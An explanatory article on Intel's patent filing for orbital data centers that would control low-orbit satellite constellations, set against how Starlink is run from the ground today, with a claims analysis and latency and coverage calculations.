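# Intel's proposal for a two-tier network of orbital data centers and simple satellites

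## How satellite constellations are run from the ground today

In August 2026 the US patent office published an application from the chipmaker Intel, *Multi-Orbit Satellite Data Center*, which proposes a two-tier satellite network. A few powerful computing satellites in higher orbits would run thousands of simple satellites close to the Earth, taking over work that operators now do in buildings on the ground. The proposed orbital data center (one or more satellites whose main job is computing) would mainly serve other satellites rather than people on Earth.

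A constellation is a group of satellites that one operator runs as a single system. Controlling a constellation means keeping its satellites working and safely apart, planning their links and routes, and assigning them users and tasks. Starlink, the internet service of the rocket company SpaceX, is by far the largest constellation, and outside researchers have measured its control system in some detail.

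### Orbits, links and the ground segment

Low Earth orbit (LEO) reaches up to about 2,000 km above the surface. *Towards Space Edge Computing and Onboard AI for Real-Time Teleoperations* (Gardill, Kinsner and colleagues, 2023) puts its lower edge at about 160 km and the time to circle the planet at about 90 minutes. Geostationary orbit (GEO) lies 35,786 km above the equator. A satellite there takes one day to circle the Earth, so it stays over one point on the ground and a fixed antenna can stay pointed at it. Medium Earth orbit (MEO) lies between LEO and GEO. Sun-synchronous orbits, which are not defined by height, are near-polar orbits that keep a fixed angle to the Sun. In a dawn-dusk sun-synchronous orbit, a satellite is in sunlight almost all the time.

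A satellite in a high orbit covers a large part of the Earth, but signals take longer to reach it. If a user sends a request to a server through a geostationary satellite and the answer returns the same way, the signal travels the 35,786 km between the ground and the satellite four times, which takes about 477 milliseconds at the speed of light. Gardill and colleagues give 477 to 600 ms in practice for geostationary satellites, and 25 to 88 ms for satellites in low Earth orbit.

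LEO satellites have a shorter delay, but they cross the sky so quickly that antennas on the ground have to switch to another one every 3 to 12 minutes, according to Menth, Flüchter and Haala (2026), in *Software-Defined Internet Integration of Satellite Networks (SDISN)*. Continuous service over the whole planet therefore takes many satellites. The satellite phone network Iridium uses 66, while the newer broadband constellations have hundreds or thousands, and someone has to plan all the switching.

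The ground segment of a satellite system consists of the antennas, control centers and data centers on Earth that run it. In an internet constellation, the main antenna sites are the gateways, which connect the satellites to the network on the ground. Behind the gateways are points of presence, where the operator's network meets the rest of the internet. Customers connect through a user terminal, usually a flat dish on a roof. In *Routing for Satellites*, Li (2025) proposes a design in which the gateways have ample computing power and handle traffic engineering, which means choosing which data takes which path.

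An inter-satellite link is a laser or radio connection between two satellites. Starlink uses lasers, each carrying up to 200 gigabits per second. A satellite over the middle of an ocean, out of range of any gateway, can use such links to pass its traffic along to a satellite that is within range of one.

### The bent pipe

For most of their history, communications satellites worked like bent pipes, receiving a signal from one place on Earth and sending it back down to another. Gardill and colleagues date this arrangement to the first commercial satellites of the 1960s and note that it lasted for more than five decades. The satellite is a simple analog relay, and all the switching and computing happens on the ground, where technicians can reach the machines.

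Imaging satellites followed a similar pattern, receiving commands from the ground and sending back raw pictures. In *Orbital Edge Computing*, Denby and Lucia (2020) showed that this scales badly. A satellite at 410 km circles the Earth in 92.9 minutes. If it needs a ten-minute session to send down 15 gigabytes of pictures, one perfectly placed ground station can serve nine satellites per orbit, and a constellation of 1,000 needs 112 stations. If each satellite instead sorts its own pictures and sends only the interesting ones, which Denby and Lucia assume come to 0.75 gigabytes, sending them takes 30 seconds and six stations are enough. The exact ratio depends on that assumption, but 112 is, if anything, too low, because in their simulation stations stood idle for part of the time and many satellites got less than their full ten minutes.

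Engineers still call the path that Starlink traffic takes a "bent pipe", although Starlink satellites do much more than relay data. In the simplest case, data goes from the dish to one satellite and straight down to a gateway. Mohan, Ferguson and colleagues (2023), in *A Multifaceted Look at Starlink Performance*, measured a round trip of about 40 ms for this leg almost everywhere they tested. When no gateway is in range, lasers first carry the data from satellite to satellite, which Mohan and colleagues call an extended bent pipe. Their example is a dish on the island of Réunion that reached the internet through Frankfurt, some 9,000 km away. The data travelled nearly all of the way in space, and this route was about 60 ms faster than the undersea cable.

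### How SpaceX divides the work

SpaceX does not publish the design of its control system. The fullest description is in a patent it received in June 2026, *System and method for selecting among multiple satellite network paths* (Bohn, Nicolls and Dandekar, 2026). A patent describes ways a system could work, and Menth and colleagues rightly warn that the live network may differ. Still, much of the patent's description matches what outsiders have measured.

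A group of programs on the ground, which the inventors call satellite operations services, is central to running the constellation. One program handles telemetry, the stream of status reports from the machines. It tracks where each satellite is and where it will be, and how quickly and accurately its antennas turn. It tracks the same information for the gateways, along with a weather forecast for each site, since rain weakens the signal. Commands go the other way, from the ground programs through a gateway to the satellite.

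A second program, the topology service, uses these reports to plan the network. It divides time into slots of 10 to 20 seconds, for example 15. For each slot, it decides which satellites may serve each patch of ground, which gateway each satellite connects to, and which satellites point their lasers at each other. The schedule goes out five to ten minutes ahead, with instructions on where to aim. Sending it later would risk it arriving after the antennas have to turn, and sending it earlier would mean planning with old information about faults, weather and demand.

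So software on the ground sets the layout of the laser network, and a third ground program, the steering service, manages the routes that data takes through it. The satellite's computer carries out the plan by pointing each laser at its partner at the scheduled time and forwarding the traffic.

Each user terminal, or dish, makes the final choice of which satellite it uses. The center sends each patch of ground a list of candidates, and the dishes there pick from it with the help of their own maps of the trees and buildings that block their view. The center receives their choices afterwards. At least two of the candidates lead to different gateways through entirely separate satellites, so if one path fails, a dish can switch to the other by itself. Bohn and colleagues write that detecting a fault centrally and sending out a new route "adds unacceptable delays" for the user, so SpaceX's engineers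 left this one decision to the dish, which detects the fault first.

Collision avoidance has shifted furthest from ground control to the satellites themselves. Starlink satellites use an autonomous system that starts a maneuver when the chance of a collision rises above 3 in 10 million, as Pultarova (2026) reports in *Every SpaceX Starlink satellite has to dodge a collision almost weekly*. The usual industry threshold is 1 in 10,000. Controllers don't have to approve each burn, and SpaceX generally moves its own satellite without first negotiating with the other satellite's owner.

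The information behind those burns still depends on people and computers on Earth. In its half-yearly report to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US regulator that licenses it, SpaceX (2026) says operators upload predicted orbits to a shared website, where a US military squadron screens them for close approaches every eight hours. SpaceX complains that some operators upload nothing for long periods and that others post orbits no satellite could fly. Chinese and Russian operators often share neither orbits nor contact details. SpaceX also coordinated directly with other operators hundreds of times in six months. When a foreign satellite passes through Starlink's altitudes, its owner usually agrees to handle risks well ahead of time, and SpaceX takes over as the closest approach draws near.

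### Measuring the 15-second schedule

Researchers found the schedule well before SpaceX received its 2026 patent. In *Making Sense of Constellations* (2023), Tanveer, Puchol and colleagues connected small computers to four Starlink dishes, three in the United States and one in western Europe. Each computer sent a packet every 20 ms to a server next to the matching point of presence, so the ordinary internet added almost nothing to the delay. The delay held fairly steady between jumps, which came at the 12th, 27th, 42nd and 57th second of every minute at all four sites throughout the measurements.

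Tanveer and colleagues then identified the satellite serving each dish, which Starlink's app no longer shows. Each dish keeps a 123-by-123-pixel image of the tracks of satellites that recently served it. The researchers compared images taken 15 seconds apart to isolate the newest track, then matched it against public orbit data. In a check of 500 cases, the automatic match agreed with the researchers' matching by eye more than 99% of the time.

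A dish had 35 to 44 satellites in view on average, and the choice among them was far from random:

- Only 30% of the available satellites stood more than 45 degrees above the horizon, yet the scheduler took 80% of its picks from there. One reason is a rule that keeps LEO systems from transmitting across the part of the sky that geostationary satellites use.
- When both sunlit and dark satellites were available, it picked a sunlit one 72.3% of the time. A satellite in the Earth's shadow runs on its battery.
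- It favored recently launched satellites over old ones.

The researchers built a model from these patterns, and its top five predictions included the right kind of satellite 65% of the time, compared with 22% for a baseline that always picked the most common kinds. They attributed the remaining errors to factors they could not observe, such as how busy each satellite was.

Mohan and colleagues found that the delay jumps even when the dish does not change satellites. They first compared a dish in Munich with one in Edinburgh, too far apart to share a satellite, and the jumps at the two sites lined up in time. They then shielded the Edinburgh dish with a sheet of metal until it could see only 13% of the usual candidate satellites, and picked out moments when exactly one was in view. The dish could not switch satellites, but the delay still jumped on the 15-second mark. They concluded that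 a global scheduler reassigns the whole path each time, including radio frequencies and capacity.

Menth and colleagues cite a later study by Cech, Mohan and Ott (2026), which also found that each reconfiguration resets the user's share of bandwidth and interrupts the connection for about 50 ms, whether or not the satellite changes. These interruptions take up about a third of one percent of the time. Most users will never notice them, though Mohan and colleagues saw the picture stutter in a cloud gaming test.

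Tanveer and colleagues also found a second, faster layer of control. Within each 15-second window, the delays fell into parallel bands a few milliseconds apart, as expected if each dish were assigned a turn to transmit. They attribute this pattern to a scheduler on board the satellite, which SpaceX had described in an earlier patent. They are less certain about this than about the 15-second cycle, and say that identifying the mechanism needs further work.

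These measurements don't show where the global scheduler runs. The jumps in Munich and Edinburgh would line up in the same way if the controlling computer were in orbit. The evidence that it is on the ground comes from SpaceX documents and an incident one afternoon in 2025.

### The outage of July 2025

On 24 July 2025, at about 3 p.m. on the US east coast, Starlink stopped working around the world. It had more than 6 million users in roughly 140 countries, and as many as 61,000 of them reported the outage on the tracking site Downdetector. Michael Nicolls, Starlink's vice president of engineering, wrote on X that service had mostly returned after 2.5 hours. He blamed the "failure of key internal software services that operate the core network" (Pakistan Today, *Elon Musk's Starlink network suffers rare global outage*, 2025).

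A few days later, SpaceX told its resellers that a rare mix of factors had set off the failure during a software upgrade to Starlink's "ground-based compute clusters" (ISPreview, 2025). Mezha's *The cause of the global Starlink outage was technical work* adds that the clusters became overloaded, which brought down essential services, and that some customers still had trouble the next day. The network monitoring company ThousandEyes saw connections return at different times in different places, which its *Starlink Outage Analysis* interprets as a sign of a control system restarting and working out routes across thousands of moving satellites. The analysis also states that the constellation's control software runs on the upgraded clusters.

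Bloomberg's *SpaceX's Starlink Says Network Restored After Outage* (2025) put the constellation at roughly 8,000 satellites that week. SpaceX's account gives no indication of a fault on any of them. The satellites were presumably working, but most customers could not use them for two and a half hours because software on the ground had failed. If the live network resembles the patent, each dish's spare path would have been little help, since both paths come from the same central schedule. A satellite that stopped receiving instructions from the center would have run out of them in about ten minutes.

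This is an argument against relying on a single controller whose failure can affect the whole network at once, but not for moving the controller into space. A botched upgrade could also overload a computing cluster in orbit, where technicians could not reach it in person.

### What gets harder with thousands of satellites

Starlink has grown since then, passing 11,000 satellites in orbit on 19 August 2026, according to Space Daily's *On 19 August 2026, SpaceX pushed its Starlink constellation past 11,000 satellites* (2026). A count from that June found 15,711 active satellites of all kinds, up from fewer than 2,000 at the start of 2019, according to Space Daily's *At the start of 2019, fewer than 2,000 active satellites circled Earth* (2026). Just under 66% of the 15,711 were Starlink's. SpaceX kept launching into the autumn, but November was the first month in four years without a Starlink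 launch on its Falcon 9 rocket, Wall (2026) noted in *A vision of the future*.

Other operators are following SpaceX. Menth and colleagues list Amazon's constellation, with nearly 400 satellites in orbit and 3,236 planned, and the Chinese Qianfan, which aims for 13,904 by 2030. SpaceX has asked the FCC for permission to grow to 100,000 satellites.

The difficulty of keeping satellites apart grows faster than their number. Tommaso Sgobba, who directs the International Association for the Advancement of Space Safety, told Pultarova that doubling the satellites in one layer of orbits roughly quadruples the pairs that could meet. If they all shared a layer, 11,000 satellites would form about 60 million pairs, and 100,000 would form 5 billion. These are upper limits because most pairs never come near each other, but maneuvers have also risen steeply. The counts below come from SpaceX's reports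 to the FCC, the earlier ones as reported by Pultarova and Advanced Television's *Starlink explains real risks of orbital collision* (2025).

| Half-year | Starlink avoidance maneuvers |
|---|---|
| June to November 2024 | 50,666 |
| December 2024 to May 2025 | 144,404 |
| June to November 2025 | 148,696 |
| December 2025 to May 2026 | 207,152 |

The jump in the second row is partly an artifact. SpaceX lowered its threshold for maneuvering around then, which makes the figures hard to compare, as de Selding pointed out in *Starlink performed 144,000 collision-avoidance maneuvers between December and May*. The latest figure works out at more than 1,100 maneuvers a day, or one every 76 seconds. That is too many for a control room to assess by hand, which alone justifies the autonomous system.

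The remaining danger is less clear. Hugh Lewis, a professor of astronautics at the University of Birmingham, told Pultarova that each maneuver leaves a collision risk of about one in a million, and that Starlink could reach its millionth maneuver by June 2027, which works out to about one expected collision by then. But SpaceX already moves a satellite when the predicted risk reaches 3 in 10 million, which is lower than the risk Lewis assumes remains after a maneuver, so his estimate looks too high unless the predictions are poor. Sgobba thinks they are. In his view, satellites often burn fuel "dodging ghosts" because drag from the upper atmosphere changes with space weather in ways that nobody can forecast well.

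The work of planning the network grows as well. One version of the design in SpaceX's patent gives each satellite five laser terminals, so 11,000 satellites could have up to 27,500 laser links at any moment. The plan has to cover these links, the gateways and millions of dishes in every 15-second slot, and there are 5,760 slots a day. Each avoidance maneuver also shifts a satellite slightly from its planned position. Partly for that reason, researchers cited by Menth and colleagues argue that routes computed in advance are not enough.

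Having the satellites do all of the routing would be difficult. If each satellite forwarded packets by the customer's internet address, it would need an entry for every customer, potentially millions, and those entries would go out of date every few minutes as satellites pass overhead. Menth and colleagues therefore want to keep satellites simple, since a satellite has to be light and durable and has little power to spare for computing. In their proposal, a controller works out the paths and the satellites only follow short instructions attached to each packet.

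So far, operators have moved on board the decisions that a satellite can make from its own situation and some data from the ground, namely whether to dodge a possible collision and which dish transmits next. Jobs that require a view of the whole constellation, above all planning links and routes, are still done on the ground. Intel would move those jobs to a higher orbit.

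## What Intel's patent filing describes

Intel's design had been public for three years before the August 2026 application drew attention to it. It was first published on 29 June 2023 as *Multi-Orbit Satellite Data Center*, US 2023/0208510, and was granted as patent US 12,542,604 B2 in February 2026. The application of 6 August 2026, US 2026/0230175 A1, is a continuation of that patent, according to the Tom's Hardware article *Intel's proposed orbital data centers would manage thousands of simple LEO satellites*. A continuation lets an applicant seek further claims using the description and filing date of an earlier application. Claims are the numbered sentences that define what a patent's owner can stop others from doing. The three documents therefore share one description, and only their claims can differ.

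The US patent office normally publishes an application 18 months after its earliest filing date, so Intel probably first filed around December 2021. US law allows a continuation only while the earlier application is pending, so Intel must have filed the continuation by February 2026.

The design seems to have grown out of Intel's work on edge computing, which places computers close to the people and devices that use them instead of in distant data centers. Palermo, Guim Bernat and colleagues (2023) had already applied the idea to satellites in *Edge Computing in Satellite Connectivity Environments*, an Intel application filed on 24 December 2020. Palermo, Parker and colleagues (2025) described fast paths between satellites in *Ultra-low latency inter-satellite communication links*, a patent Intel applied for in June 2022 and received in April 2025. Much of the multi-orbit filing is also about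 edge computing. Only five of its twenty numbered figures, 10 to 14, show the new design. The others cover satellite links to mobile phone networks, edge computing in general and ordinary computer hardware.

Intel's first filing predates the current rush to put AI computing in orbit. According to the law firm Sterne Kessler's *When the Cloud Leaves Earth* (2026), such projects moved from theoretical experiments to funded engineering programs only in the past year. One of the newcomers, Starcloud, has flown an Nvidia H100 chip and asked the FCC to approve 88,000 satellites. Caltech's patent on space-based data centers is based on a 2023 provisional application, so Intel's is probably older.

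### The problem Intel set out to solve

Intel starts from the kind of ground control that SpaceX uses. Servers on Earth calculate routing tables, which list where each satellite should pass data next. The calculations have to account for exclusion zones, where the satellites must not provide service, and they become more complicated and more frequent as a constellation gets busier.

In *Multi-Orbit Satellite Data Center*, Intel argues for putting the computing on satellites in higher orbits, which "can be fewer and last longer", rather than on LEO satellites. Keeping delays short requires thousands of satellites close to the Earth, so each one has to be cheap. They also wear out within a few years because they keep firing their thrusters to hold their orbits. Intel attributes this to the Earth's gravity and damage from solar storms, but the main cause is drag from the thin upper atmosphere,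 which solar storms make denser. An operator that put a powerful computer on every LEO satellite would have to buy thousands of these computers and replace them every few years.

This argument is reasonable but dated, because Starlink satellites already make some decisions on board. Intel's upper tier would take over the work that requires a view of the whole constellation.

### The orbits of the upper tier

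Intel leaves open where the computing satellites would fly. It names three options and gives rough heights for each, with the LEO constellation at about 1,000 km:

- Medium Earth orbit, at about 6,000 km.
- Geostationary orbit, at about 36,000 km.
- A high elliptical orbit, a long oval with heights between 2,000 and 40,000 km. A satellite on such an orbit slows down as it climbs and spends most of its time near the far end. Intel suggests placing the ends of the oval near populous regions such as North America.

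The upper tier could be a single satellite, or a group spread over several of these orbits and joined by inter-satellite links into one data center. Intel gives no number beyond "one or more".

The most detailed drawings put the data center in the high elliptical orbit, and Intel calls it the "brain" in the sky. That satellite communicates with satellites in MEO, which link to the LEO constellation, which links to the ground. The network in these drawings therefore has three levels. Press accounts call it "two-tier," which is accurate only if the MEO satellites count as part of the upper tier. There is some reason to count them that way, since Intel also lets them share the computing and take over when something fails.

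Intel lists the links the network could use. High elliptical satellites can connect to each other, to GEO and to MEO. MEO satellites can also connect to each other and to LEO, and LEO satellites can connect to each other. Because no listed link joins LEO directly to GEO or to a high elliptical orbit, a control center in GEO would have to send orders to LEO through a high elliptical satellite and then a MEO satellite. Elsewhere, Intel describes a chain of links that places GEO right next to LEO, so it apparently had not settled on one arrangement. Patent lawyers often keep such options open on purpose, because competitors could more easily design around a description tied to one orbit.

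### What the upper tier does for the lower tier

Intel groups the work of the upper tier into network processing, computing, and the coordination of links between satellites.

Network processing is the largest part. Intel calls it mission planning and scheduling, and it does much the same job as SpaceX's ground-based topology and steering services. LEO satellites send up telemetry about their orbits, battery levels, antennas and clocks. The control center, which Intel calls a network operations center, uses this telemetry to create routing tables. It also schedules when each satellite's antennas are on and which frequencies they use, both for the antennas that face the Earth and for those that face the neighboring satellites ahead, behind, to the left and to the right.

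By setting that schedule, the control center also decides which inter-satellite links exist at any moment and which of them carry a given stream of data. In the version with a data center in a high elliptical orbit, the control center directs the links among the MEO satellites as well. Intel would use lasers or V-band radio (roughly 40 to 75 gigahertz) between the tiers. Rain and air weaken both signals on the way to the ground, but not in the vacuum between satellites.

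Computing is the least developed part of the filing. In one figure, the LEO constellation sends a request to a data center in a higher orbit and receives the result. Intel writes that the data center could run AI and machine learning on data that originates in space, but it does not work through an example. The imaging satellites that Denby and Lucia studied would be a natural one. A laser link as fast as Starlink's could send 15 gigabytes of their pictures to another satellite in 0.6 seconds, whereas sending them to the ground takes ten minutes. The data center could then pick out the interesting pictures, although its links would have to span a much greater distance than Starlink's usually do.

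The filing is about routes, links and computing, and Intel does not describe collision avoidance as a job for the upper tier. An operator could add the task, because the telemetry may include a satellite's position and the state of its thrusters, and Intel notes that the thrusters need control.

### What stays in low Earth orbit and on the ground

| Place | Work in Intel's design |
|---|---|
| Upper tier | Plans routes and antenna schedules, directs inter-satellite links, takes on computing jobs |
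| Lower tier | Connects users, forwards data, reports its condition, carries out commands |
| Ground segment | Runs gateways and ordinary data centers, keeps a control center that can hand over control and take it back |

A LEO satellite in this design has batteries, solar panels, thrusters and antennas, with only enough computing for "a few control commands". In some of the background figures, it has a small computer for handling requests from the ground. Intel expects that computer to run short of power and storage, and would then move some jobs to ground stations.

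Intel writes that an operator could keep its LEO constellation as it is and change only who controls it. That looks optimistic, because the antennas Intel lists for a LEO satellite point down at the Earth or sideways at its neighbors, not up at a higher tier. An operator might be able to aim a side-facing laser upward, but that would leave one fewer laser for carrying traffic. Every satellite in an existing constellation would also need new software before the higher tier could control it.

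Much of the ground segment would remain. Customers use a satellite network to reach the internet, which is mostly on the ground, so the gateways would stay. The control center on Earth would also stay in most of what Intel describes. Intel says that a data center in space "may be fully autonomous and not need any ground-based control", but far more of the filing describes an arrangement in which two control centers take turns.

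### How control passes between Earth and orbit

One control center is on the ground and the other is in the upper tier. Either can do all of the planning and scheduling, and one is in charge at any given time.

While the ground center is in charge, it works much like SpaceX's, but it also sends the space center its entire routing database, which covers every satellite in the constellation. The space center can then take over without first working out the state of the network.

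Rules written in advance determine when control is transferred. Intel's examples of triggers include equipment failures, maintenance, disasters on the ground or in space, and space weather such as an electromagnetic storm. When conditions match a rule, the space center takes over. The satellites then send their telemetry up to the center instead of down to the ground, and the center sends them commands.

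The space center has its own trigger rules for handing control back. Until then, it can send its updated routing database to the ground center, if that center is online, to keep the copy on Earth current. A severe solar storm is a likely reason to hand back control, since it could damage computers in a high orbit while those on Earth keep running.

Intel's account of the handover doesn't explain how the space center would determine whether a silent ground center has failed or only the link between them is down. It also doesn't explain how to prevent conflicting commands if the space center takes over while the ground center is still working. For example, one center could tell a satellite to point its laser left while the other tells it to point right. Operators of computing clusters on Earth usually handle this problem by requiring a majority of several machines to agree on which one is in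 charge. Intel's two centers cannot form a majority if they disagree, so an operator would need at least one more.

The copy of the routing database also has to be up to date. If a constellation planned only minutes ahead, as SpaceX's patent describes, a space center with an hour-old copy would have to replan everything from new telemetry before it could send useful commands.

### Rerouting around a failed link

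Intel's filing lists antenna faults and other failures among the triggers, but it does not trace one through the system. The filing's handover steps can be applied to a simple case. Suppose the forward laser on a LEO satellite breaks, so the satellite can no longer reach the one ahead of it, and the ground center is in charge.

1. The satellite reports the broken antenna in its telemetry, and the report reaches the ground center.
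2. The ground center compares the report with its trigger rules. If one of them applies, it orders the space center to take control and sends over the latest routing data.
3. The space center works out a new route. Traffic that used to go straight ahead could go to the neighbor on the right, then forward, then back to the left.
4. The space center sends new commands to the satellites on that route. The neighbors turn on the antennas that face each other, on the frequencies in the new schedule, and the satellite with the broken laser stops sending data forward.
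5. The LEO satellites carry out the commands, and the traffic takes the detour.
6. When a rule for returning control applies, the ground center takes over again, with a copy of the new routes.

Step 2 does little for the customer in this case. The ground center already has the telemetry and routing data, so it could work out the detour without the handover. Moving control of thousands of satellites because one antenna has failed would add risk without an obvious benefit. The handover makes more sense when the fault is in the ground segment, for example after an earthquake at the control center or a failure of the antennas that upload commands.

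The Starlink outage of July 2025, which began in computing clusters on the ground, was a fault of that kind. A second control center with a recent copy of the routes could have kept the network going if the operator had not installed the same faulty upgrade there. But it would have needed a way to take over without an order from the failing clusters. Intel's figures allow for two versions of this takeover. In one, the ground center checks the rules and sends the order. In the other, the data center in orbit receives the rules along with the routing information, which suggests that it could check them itself. Only the second version would work if the ground center failed completely.

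### What the first claim covers

The 2023 publication of *Multi-Orbit Satellite Data Center* has 20 claims. Two of them are independent, meaning that they stand on their own, and the others add details to these two. Claim 1 describes a computing system and claim 11 describes the same steps as a method. In plain words, claim 1 covers a computer with instructions to do three things:

- Collect routing data and telemetry about the paths that data takes through a LEO constellation.
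- Recognize from this data that control of those paths should change.
- Send at least one command to a control center located off the Earth, which makes that center take control of the paths.

Claim 1 covers a computer that hands over control. The powerful satellite featured in the headlines appears in that claim only as the recipient of a command. Claim 2 places the computer in a data center on the ground, and claims 3 and 4 add that the space center takes over planning and scheduling, using routing data from the ground.

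Claim 1 does not mention higher orbits, which first appear in claim 10, so as written it would also cover a control center on another LEO satellite. But it requires a change of control. An operator that always ran its constellation from orbit would seem to fall outside the claim, even though that is the simplest version of the idea.

Claims 5 and 6 cover rerouting between inter-satellite links and the choice of frequencies and antennas. Claims 7 and 8 list reasons for a handover, such as battery levels, antenna faults, weather and maintenance. Claim 9 adds control over computing jobs, in coordination with a data center on the ground or in space. Claims 12 to 20 repeat all of this for the method.

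These are the claims Intel originally requested. Patent examiners often make applicants narrow their claims before granting a patent, and this patent was granted in February 2026, more than two and a half years after this publication. The continuation gives Intel another chance to claim parts of the same description, possibly including the orbital data center itself or the computing service it offers to LEO satellites. Intel cannot use it to add anything missing from the original description.

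### The advantages Intel states

Intel supports its case mostly with reasoning. The filing contains few numbers about satellites, and none of them compares a control center in orbit with one on the ground.

The filing's best-supported point is that a LEO constellation needs many satellites. In Intel's example, one satellite covers an area with a radius of 500 km for 8 minutes every 12 hours, so covering the area all day would take 90 satellites passing one after another with no overlap. This helps explain why an operator would want each satellite to be cheap. But Intel gives no prices, weights or lifetimes for either tier, so the filing cannot show that a few powerful satellites in higher orbits would cost less than the buildings they replace.

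Intel also expects faster reactions to events in real time, but it doesn't give the delay between the tiers. It puts the delay to a LEO satellite at as little as 1 ms, which would require the satellite to be only about 300 km up. A signal takes more than 3 ms to reach the 1,000 km orbit in Intel's figure. The other delays in the filing, from under 1 ms at the user's device to 100 ms or more at a distant cloud data center, are for networks on the ground, and Intel offers them only as illustrations. A control center at 6,000 km would be at least 5,000 km from satellites at 1,000 km, farther than an antenna on the ground directly below them. It could react faster only by avoiding some other delay, such as the wait for a satellite to come within range of a ground station.

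The third advantage in the filing is less radio interference, because ground stations would no longer have to upload routes to the LEO satellites. The effect is probably small, because customers' data would still travel between the ground and LEO, and one of Intel's figures already shows control traffic on a separate frequency band.

Redundancy is the most convincing of the stated advantages, though Intel gives no failure rates for it either. An earthquake, a power cut or an attack on the ground segment would not affect computers in a high orbit. But a second control center on another continent could provide much of the same protection, and it would be cheaper to build and technicians could repair it. A backup in orbit makes the most sense for an operator that fears losing contact with most of its ground stations at once, as a military might.

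### How it differs from satellites that sell AI computing

Tom's Hardware calls Intel's patent application "a different proposition" from SpaceX's and Google's plans for AI satellites, because Intel's data centers would mainly serve the satellite network itself. In *Starmind*, SpaceX promises AI computing "for Earth" from satellites that send results down through Starlink. Google Research's *Exploring a space-based, scalable AI infrastructure system design* describes a cluster of satellites that runs machine learning in near-constant sunlight.

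Intel's data centers would orbit higher than most others proposed because they serve a different purpose. GAO, the US Congress's audit office, notes that most proposals for data centers in space use low Earth orbits (LEO), which cost less to reach and allow faster communication with the ground. Some of these orbits also offer almost continuous sunlight. These advantages suit a company whose customers are on Earth and whose chips need a lot of power. Intel's customers would be the LEO satellites, and a data center can reach more of them from a higher orbit. Planning routes should also take far less power than training or running large AI models, though Intel gives no figure for its satellites.

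The filing also allows for customers on the ground. One of the background figures shows a satellite that processes requests from ground stations, and Intel says users could be on Earth or in space, including at stations on the Moon. Intel also mentions AI several times. A company that built the upper tier could sell its spare computing power to anyone with a link to the network. The published claims don't depend on that business, though, and the figures that show the new design are about running satellites.

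## Delay, coverage and links when control moves to a higher orbit

Geometry determines both the delay between Intel's two tiers and the share of a constellation that one control satellite could have in view. In the example below, the lower tier is a shell (a layer of satellites at the same height) 550 km above the Earth, and the upper tier is either in GEO or in MEO at about 8,060 km. The Luxembourg operator SES already uses that MEO height for its 13 O3b mPOWER internet satellites. Boeing's *Delivery of O3b mPOWER satellites set to complete constellation for high-speed service* (2026) announced the delivery of the last three.

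The example rests on these assumptions:

- The Earth is a sphere with a radius of 6,371 km, and the LEO satellites fill the shell evenly.
- Signals travel at the speed of light, and processing takes no time.
- A link between satellites has to pass at least 100 km above the ground, which keeps it clear of nearly all of the atmosphere.
- Satellites that share a laser link in LEO are 2,000 km apart.
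- A ground antenna can use any satellite at least 10 degrees above the horizon.

Much of Starlink flew at 550 km until recently, but SpaceX planned to lower about 4,400 of those satellites to 480 km during 2026, according to RCR Wireless' *Starlink to lower satellite orbit for enhanced space safety*. Using 480 km instead of 550 km would change the delays below by about a quarter of a millisecond and the coverage by one or two percentage points.

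### How long a command takes

A command reaches a LEO satellite fastest when the control satellite is directly above it. The command then travels 7,510 km from MEO, which takes 25 ms, or 35,236 km from GEO, which takes 118 ms. For a LEO satellite at the edge of the control satellite's view, the delay rises to 51 ms from MEO and 147 ms from GEO. Reacting to an event requires a report to the control satellite and a command back, so the round trip takes 50 to 102 ms for MEO and 235 to 294 ms for GEO.

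A ground antenna is much closer. A satellite straight overhead is 550 km away, and one 10 degrees above the horizon is about 1,800 km away, so a command arrives in 2 to 6 ms.

Most LEO satellites are not above one of their operator's antennas at any given moment, though, and each 2,000 km laser hop toward one takes 6.7 ms. Five hops and the downlink take 35 to 39 ms. *Ultra Reliable Low Latency Routing in LEO Satellite Constellations* (2023) gives 71 ms for a five-hop Starlink path, which implies hops about twice as long. With 2,000 km hops, a MEO satellite directly overhead is faster to reach than the ground once the nearest ground station is about four hops away. If the MEO satellite is at the edge of view, the ground station must be about eight hops away.

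Excluding processing time, a LEO satellite could reach a ground station on the opposite side of the planet sooner than it could reach GEO. The two most distant points in the shell are half a circle apart, 21,740 km, which a signal could cover in 73 ms. Laser links form a grid, so the real path zigzags, but even a path 40% longer would take only 102 ms. An operator with ground stations on several continents would have much shorter delays.

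### How much of the shell one satellite sees

Imagine a line from the control satellite that just clears the atmosphere and continues until it meets the LEO shell on the other side. That meeting point is the farthest the control satellite can see. The angle between the two satellites, measured at the Earth's center, is:

θ = arccos(r / r_high) + arccos(r / r_low)

Here r is the distance from the Earth's center to the point where the line passes closest to the ground, 6,471 km. The lower orbit's radius, r_low, is 6,921 km. The higher orbit's radius, r_high, is 14,431 km for MEO or 42,157 km for GEO. The angle is 84 degrees for MEO and 102 degrees for GEO.

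The visible part of the shell is a cap that covers (1 − cos θ) / 2 of the sphere. One MEO satellite therefore has 45% of the shell in view, and one GEO satellite has 60%. The GEO figure is more than half because the shell extends beyond the edge of the Earth, so some satellites on the far side are visible.

By the same method, only 1.7% of the shell is visible from a single ground site. A LEO satellite stays in view of that site for at most eight minutes per pass, but could stay in view of a MEO control satellite for about an hour if the two orbits lined up well.

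Three GEO satellites spaced evenly around the equator would cover the whole shell. The points farthest from all three are above the poles, 90 degrees away, and each satellite's coverage extends to 102 degrees. Two satellites on opposite sides of the Earth would also cover it, but the Earth would block the link between them, while each of three satellites would have a line of sight to the other two.

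Three MEO satellites above the equator would miss the polar regions, because their view reaches only 84 degrees. They would still cover every LEO satellite below about 78 degrees of latitude. SES says global service needs six MEO satellites, but its customers are on the ground, which is harder to cover than a shell 550 km up.

*Verification of the Outer Space Treaty with active interrogation* (2026) counted 7,852 Starlink satellites in their working orbits in March 2026. If they were all in the example's shell, these shares would put about 3,500 in view of one MEO satellite and 4,700 in view of one GEO satellite. Real constellations are less evenly spread, because satellites bunch up near the highest latitudes their orbits reach.

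This wide view would help most in a constellation without laser links, where a satellite may wait an hour or more for its next ground station. An upper tier would shorten that wait to a fraction of a second, as Starlink's lasers already do.

### Weaker signals and thousands of partners

A signal spreads out as it travels, so its strength falls with the square of the distance. A 7,510 km link to MEO is (7,510 / 2,000)², or 14, times weaker than a 2,000 km link between LEO neighbors, and the link to GEO is 310 times weaker. At the edge of view, these factors rise to 59 and 486.

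If the data rate fell in proportion to signal strength, a laser that carries 200 gigabits per second between LEO neighbors would carry about 14 gigabits per second to MEO and 0.6 to GEO. Sending 15 gigabytes of satellite images, which takes 0.6 seconds between neighbors, would take about 9 seconds to MEO and 3 minutes to GEO. Routes and telemetry involve much less data, so the weaker signal mostly affects the computing jobs that Intel wants the upper tier to run.

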